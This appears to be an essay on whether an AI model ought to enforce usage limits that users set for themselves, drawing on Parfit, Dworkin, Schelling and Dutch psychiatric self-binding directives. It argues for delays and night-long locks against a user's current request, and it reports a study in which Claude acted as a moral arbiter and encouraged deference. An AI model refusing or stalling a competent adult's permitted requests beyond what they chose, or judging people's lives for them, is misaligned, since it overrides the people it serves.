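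Parfit, a philosopher of personal identity, sharpened the problem with a story. A young Russian nobleman expects to inherit land and wants the peasants to have it. He fears that his ideals will fade, so he signs a document that gives the land away and that only his wife can revoke. As Futility Closet's *Persons and Promises* (2016) retells it, he asks her to promise to regard any later husband without those ideals as a corrupted self, and to refuse what that man asks. Years later he inherits the land but has lost his ideals, and he tries to release her from the promise. She thinks he can't, because the man she promised no longer exists.

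*Parfit and the Russians* replies that treating the young man and the older man as different selves also takes away the young man's authority over the older one. If the older man is a different self, and so can't release the wife from her promise, then the young man could not commit him to giving up his inheritance.

In *Later selves and moral principles*, Parfit (1973) treats the connection between a person's earlier and later selves as a matter of degree, and holds that past commitments may bind less as that connection weakens. A person changes very little between Sunday and Tuesday, so a limit set on Sunday should lose little force by Tuesday, but one set three years ago, before a new job and a baby, may bind them less. An assistant that stores limits indefinitely should therefore sometimes ask whether they still apply.

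People can also be wrong about what they will want. In *Dworkin on Dementia*, Dresser (1995) disagrees with Dworkin and argues that doctors should sometimes disregard a directive to hasten death if the patient can still enjoy and take part in life. In *Dementia, Disability, and Advance Medical Directives*, Dresser (2018) adds that people often overestimate how much an illness or injury would harm their well-being, and many adapt to it. Their concerns also change, and some forget the values behind their directive.

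A person who sets an evening limit is also making a prediction, but a much easier one, because they have already lived through many evenings like it. Dresser's objection applies more strongly to a limit that someone sets on their first day with an assistant, before they know what they will use it for.

Even if the forecast is right, the later refusal has a drawback. *Advance decisions in dementia* argues that people with dementia keep some claim to make their own choices because choosing gives them a sense of liberty. An adult whose assistant turns them away at night also loses a little of that sense, even if they had asked it to.

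Elster once compared constitutions to Ulysses' rope, as devices by which a society binds itself. His chapter *Ulysses Unbound* (2009) notes that many writers have made this argument, and quotes Spinoza on the ancient Persians, whose kings could not repeal established laws. Elster later came to think the comparison misleading, because people who write constitutions often want to bind somebody else, such as their opponents or a later majority.

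Daniel 6, the biblical chapter that Spinoza cites, illustrates Elster's later view better than his earlier one, because officials bind the king even though he signs the law himself. They want to destroy Daniel, so they persuade King Darius to ban prayer to anyone except the king for thirty days, and then they catch Daniel praying. Darius spends the day trying to save him, but he can't repeal his own law and has to send Daniel to the lions.

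Schelling found a similar objection to enforceable vows the most persuasive. He warned that once people can prove they have bound themselves, employers, courts and spouses can demand that they do so. He describes a Los Angeles judge who offered a woman convicted of fraud probation instead of prison if she agreed to sterilisation. A user whose partner has talked them into "no chatting after 11 pm" may be in Darius's position, however the settings page labels the limit.

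### Patients who consent in advance to treatment they may refuse

Psychiatry has tried something close to Ulysses' order. While well, a patient can sign a self-binding directive, consenting in advance to involuntary admission and treatment under conditions the patient describes. Bipolar disorder is a common example because severe episodes can impair judgement and then pass, so people can look back and decide what should happen next time.

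*Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives* (Scholten, Efkemann and colleagues, 2023) compares Germany, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom, and finds that only the Netherlands has explicit legal rules for these directives. A Dutch patient must be at least 16 and write the directive with the professional who treats them, and an independent doctor must assess the patient's capacity to decide. The directive must describe the circumstances that trigger compulsory treatment, the treatment itself, its maximum duration and the conditions for stopping it. An earlier Dutch law (Staatsblad, 2006) also required the signatures of two psychiatrists, and the directive lapsed after a year unless the patient renewed it.

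GGZ Oost Brabant's leaflet for patients, *Zelfbindingsverklaring Wvggz*, explains that a self-binding agreement holds even if the patient doesn't consent at the time, and that patients can use it to get the kind of compulsory care they find least bad. One directive states that if the patient develops manic symptoms or stops her medication, she goes into hospital at once and starts a particular medicine.

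But a directive doesn't authorise doctors to overrule every refusal. According to Scholten and colleagues, doctors may not override a patient who still has the mental capacity to refuse. Nauta and Meynen, in *Autonomy and compulsory care in the Netherlands*, write that under the legal rule, competent objections must be respected unless the patient's life is in danger or the patient seriously endangers others. This is close to Dworkin's position on the Jehovah's Witness, though the exception for danger to life would have troubled him.

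Many people who might need such a directive like the idea. *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder* (Gergel, Das and colleagues, 2021) analysed a British survey of 932 people with the condition, 77% of whom thought a self-binding statement was a good idea. Of the 565 who gave clear reasons, 82% were in favour, and nearly nine in ten of these supporters said illness distorts their thinking. One wrote, "It is my well views and opinions that should be acted upon." Of the 65 opponents, 26 said their thinking when unwell was still valid.

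The survey probably overstates support. Only 5.6% of the people on the charity's mailing list completed it, and the question began by telling them that some people think such a statement is a good idea. Still, many respondents were judging from experience. Of those who gave reasons, 62% had been in hospital for their mental health and 34% had been detained involuntarily.

van Melle, van der Ham and colleagues (2023), in *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives*, interviewed 21 people in the Netherlands, including seven patients who had a directive. Most thought that it gave patients more control. Some added that it could prevent compulsory treatment, because showing patients what they had wanted when they were well persuaded them to accept help voluntarily. In those cases the directive worked as a reminder. The researchers warn that people who chose to have a directive were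 likely to approve of them, and that very few Dutch patients have one.

The interviews also showed how hard it is to know when a directive should take effect. One patient, whose directive allowed "a bit of excitement", found it hard to tell when this turned into hypomania, a milder form of mania. Another patient's sister phoned to warn that things were going wrong. Staff had seen the patient the day before and disagreed, but within a few weeks it was clear the sister was right.

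Practical problems can stop a directive from working at all. Legal authorisation to act on one can take more than four weeks, while a crisis can develop in days. Staff may also be unable to find the document, so researchers recommend a secure digital system (Ruhr University Bochum, 2023). An assistant would have neither problem, since the app that stores the rule also applies it.

The British respondents mostly defended binding by describing a change in their thinking so great that their earlier judgement was clearly better. Someone who wants to keep chatting about a film hasn't changed like that, so the psychiatric example doesn't justify an assistant in refusing a competent user indefinitely. But an assistant that makes someone wait fifteen minutes needs much less justification than a hospital that confines and medicates them against their will. The Dutch safeguards suit an assistant well,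 especially the named trigger, maximum duration and expiry date.

### Three positions for an assistant

An assistant that only honours limits never has to choose between what the user decided on Sunday and what they ask for on Tuesday. It follows their latest competent decision, as doctors do in Dworkin's account. By Tuesday, the user also knows things about the past two days that they could not have foreseen on Sunday, and they don't have to explain themselves to software.

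However, Sunday's user also made a competent decision, which included asking for help to resist a later request. An assistant that appears to agree but always gives in has in effect refused to help. A defender of honouring the later request could answer that users can get this help elsewhere. That is true of the 11 pm rule, since an app such as Freedom can block the website. But a website blocker can't enforce "make me try first", because it can't tell whether a student has made an attempt.

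A reminder informs the user without removing any options. It suits what Schelling calls capture, in which people become absorbed in a novel, a puzzle or the television. "A simple interruption will sometimes rescue the captive," he writes, and someone who has been chatting for hours may well be a captive. But he notes that others will sneak back to their puzzle like addicts. Repeating the reminder every few minutes would only nag them.

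Supporters of reminders can reply that if someone sees the limit and decides to go on, the decision should stand. This is convincing when the user asked only for a reminder. But if they asked for more because reminders hadn't worked before, an assistant that only reminds them is replacing their idea of what they need with its own.

The third position is to enforce a limit only when the user asked for enforcement. This doesn't impose an outsider's view of a good life, since the user wrote the rule, chose how strict it should be and could have left it off. Withholding the option isn't neutral, because what the user wants at 11:40 pm then always overrides the limit they set earlier.

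A bedtime limit can reasonably hold for a short time against a user's plea, even though in Dworkin's example a Jehovah's Witness's competent plea for treatment overrides the far more solemn religious document in which he refused it. Doctors who followed the document would let the man die, and he could never reconsider, whereas the user loses a quarter of an hour. An assistant with an override delay also still does what the user asks, only later. Schelling points out that the law already uses delays in this way, for example by requiring two readings of a bill. Such delays keep people from acting on impulses that pass before the wait is over.

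This argument supports a short delay better than a lock until morning, which overrules Tuesday's user for the whole night. But people sometimes leave their laptop at the office for the same purpose, and nobody wrongs them by refusing to bring it to them. A night-long lock on idle chat seems acceptable for the same reason. The lock becomes harder to defend as it blocks more of what the user might need.

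### Can an assistant enforce a limit without judging the user?

Enforcing limits could change how people relate to an assistant. A user who has to explain why tonight should be an exception is asking the assistant for permission, and the assistant has to decide whether the reason is good enough.

Some people already treat Claude as this kind of authority. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used Claude models to classify 1.5 million Claude conversations from a week in December 2025. They looked for "disempowerment potential", the risk that a conversation leads someone to believe false things, make value judgements that aren't really their own, or act against their values. The most common kind of severe potential, concerning false beliefs, appeared in only 0.076% of conversations. But about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe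 potential of some kind, compared with less than 1% of those about software development.

In some of these conversations, Claude acted as a moral arbiter, calling people in the user's life "toxic" or "narcissistic" and saying what to do about them without helping the user work out their own values. In others, users called the AI "Master" or "owner", asked "may I" about basic decisions, and wanted it to discipline them. The more a user treated the AI as an authority, the more often the conversation showed disempowerment potential.

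Sharma and colleagues note that adults sometimes choose to give another person authority over them, and don't regard deference as harmful in itself. They think the risk is greatest when people defer without informed consent or safeguards. By this standard, a user who gets help with a limit they understood and chose is acting on their own values, but one who has come to feel they need Claude's approval to stay up late may not be.

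Companies can't rely on user satisfaction to tell which is happening. In user feedback, conversations with moderate or severe potential received more thumbs-up ratings than the baseline. Some people sent messages that Claude wrote for them and later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". The study did not examine usage limits, and a single conversation rarely shows what the person did next. Sharma and colleagues found that users had acted against their own values in only 0.018% of conversations, which they consider a lower bound, and detected no cases where users had actually adopted distorted value judgements.

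The simplest protection is to give the assistant little to judge. If everyone who asks to lift the limit waits fifteen minutes, users don't have to plead and the assistant doesn't have to assess their excuses. It can say that the user asked it to hold chats after eleven and that it will answer at 11:55. It shouldn't add that sleep is important, congratulate the user on stopping, or sound disappointed when they return. A limit on a kind of task, such as French homework, does need some judgement, but the assistant only has to decide whether a request falls under the limit. It should leave the student to decide whether they rely on AI too much.

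### What the user should agree to first

Since the case for enforcement rests on the user's own request, the assistant has to make sure that the user really wants the limit they seem to be asking for. Many people in the gym experiment accepted commitments they can't have wanted, so a ticked box is weak evidence that someone wants a limit. Before the limit starts, the assistant could describe a particular night: "If you write to me at 11:40 on Tuesday, I won't answer until 11:55, even if you tell me you've changed your mind." It could also begin with a week of reminders and then ask whether the user still wants the delay, so that they choose from experience.

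The limit should cover only what the user named. Dworkin insists that precedent autonomy requires an actual past decision that anticipated the present circumstances. If it were enough for a choice to fit the person's habits, other people would be constructing the person's life for them. An assistant would be doing this if it stretched "no chatting" to include spreadsheets because the user seems keen to cut down. When it is unclear whether a request falls under the limit, the assistant should answer it.

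Two further terms follow from the examples of Darius and the Los Angeles judge. The app shouldn't offer a certificate or a shared view that lets an employer or partner check whether a limit is on. The limit should also expire, perhaps after three months, unless the user renews it, so that someone who accepted it under pressure can let it end without having to defy anyone.

### The 11 pm rule on four different nights

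Suppose on Sunday the user said "no chatting after 11 pm", chose a fifteen-minute delay, and agreed to these terms. The table shows how each kind of assistant should respond at 11:40 pm on Tuesday. In the first two columns, the user asked for nothing stricter.

| What the user wants | Honour | Remind | Enforce |
|---|---|---|---|
| To talk about a film | Answer | Mention the limit, answer if the user continues | Answer at 11:55 |
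| Help with work due at 8 am | Answer | Answer, or remind once if the limit covers work | Answer, or wait until 11:55 if the limit covers work |
| Help in a medical emergency | Answer at once | Answer at once | Answer at once |
| Comfort when upset | Answer | Answer first, mention the limit later if at all | Answer first, then let the user choose |
| To cancel the limit for good | Cancel at once | Cancel at once | Cancel from the next morning |

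The film is what the user had in mind on Sunday, and it will be just as good to discuss at 11:55, so the case for enforcing the limit is as strong here as anywhere.

Whether the limit covers work is less clear. "Chatting" probably didn't include finishing a presentation, so under a narrow reading the assistant should help without the wait. But some people set a limit because they persuade themselves every evening that work is urgent. If this user gave that reason on Sunday, the wait should apply to the presentation too.

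Schelling suggests a way to think about cases in which the helper can't tell who is right, which is to consider how likely each mistake is and how much harm it would do. Let p be the chance that the need is genuine, H the harm of holding back the answer if it is, and L the harm of answering if it isn't. Assume that holding back would stop the user if they only wanted to chat. The assistant should then hold back only if

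pH < (1 − p)L, or p < L/(L + H).

In the earlier chat example, an evening of overrunning did the user 20 units of harm, so L is 20. If a fifteen-minute wait does 5 units of harm to someone with real work, the threshold is 20/25, so the delay is worthwhile unless the assistant is more than 80% sure that the work is real. A lock until morning could make the user miss the deadline. If that does 500 units of harm, the threshold falls to 20/520, and the assistant should lift the lock if there is even a 4% chance that the work is real. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a night-long lock needs far more exceptions than a short delay.

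In a medical emergency the harm of waiting might be 20,000 units, which puts the threshold at about one in a thousand. A parent who writes that their child has swallowed a battery should get an immediate answer, including advice to call emergency services, even if they said "no exceptions" on Sunday. Hardly anyone who says that has such an emergency in mind. Schelling wanted the same safeguard in his enforceable contracts. If someone in confinement screams to get out, an inspector must find out why, and can ignore the screaming only if the person wants something like cigarettes.

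A server that holds messages unread can't tell which ones are urgent, so the waiting screen needs an emergency number and a button marked "This is urgent" that lets the message through without asking for a reason. A user could press the button to talk about the film, but they would have to tell a small lie, which is probably harder than tapping "Continue".

Distress is the hardest of the four because the user may have set the limit with distress in mind. Someone who has spent several nights going over a break-up with an assistant until two in the morning, and felt worse each time, might then ask it to end their chats at 11 pm. Another user with the same rule may only have wanted to stop talking about films late at night. If the message contains any sign that the user might harm themselves, the assistant should treat it as an emergency. Such situations won't be unusual for a popular assistant,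 since Sharma and colleagues found signs of severe vulnerability in about one conversation in 300.

Even without such a sign, it is cruel to answer someone in tears with a countdown. The assistant can respond to what they wrote, ask whether there is anyone they would like to call, and then briefly mention the limit and let them decide whether to continue. Some users will learn that they can get past the limit by saying they are sad. That weakens the limit, but enforcing it when someone really is upset leaves them alone at midnight.

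Users can reduce the guesswork by planning for such nights, as Dutch patients do when they write down their warning signs and involve a relative. When a user sets an evening limit, the assistant could ask what it should do if they are upset. An answer like "tell me to ring my sister, and don't discuss my ex" would guide it much better than "no chatting".

### Cancelling the limit for good

A user may ask at 11:40 pm to delete the limit altogether. Schelling saw that any effective commitment makes such a request hard to handle. He imagines a smoker who has arranged to lose money if caught smoking, and then learns that they are terminally ill and may as well smoke. The smoker now has an excellent reason to back out of an arrangement designed to make that impossible. An assistant can't rule out that the user has an equally good reason, so it should never offer a permanent limit.

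The assistant should accept the cancellation without asking why and apply it from the next morning. Someone who has sincerely changed their mind loses one evening, but without the delay, deleting the limit would become a quicker way to discuss the film. A cancellation at 10:50 pm should also wait until morning, or users would soon learn to cancel ten minutes early.

British gambling sites make customers wait before raising a deposit limit and then confirm the increase. The confirmation step may keep a gambler from losing the rent money. For a limit on evening chats, it would favour the earlier choice too much, because users who forgot to confirm would remain under a rule they had already tried to drop. Without it, users who regret cancelling can set the limit again by typing one sentence.
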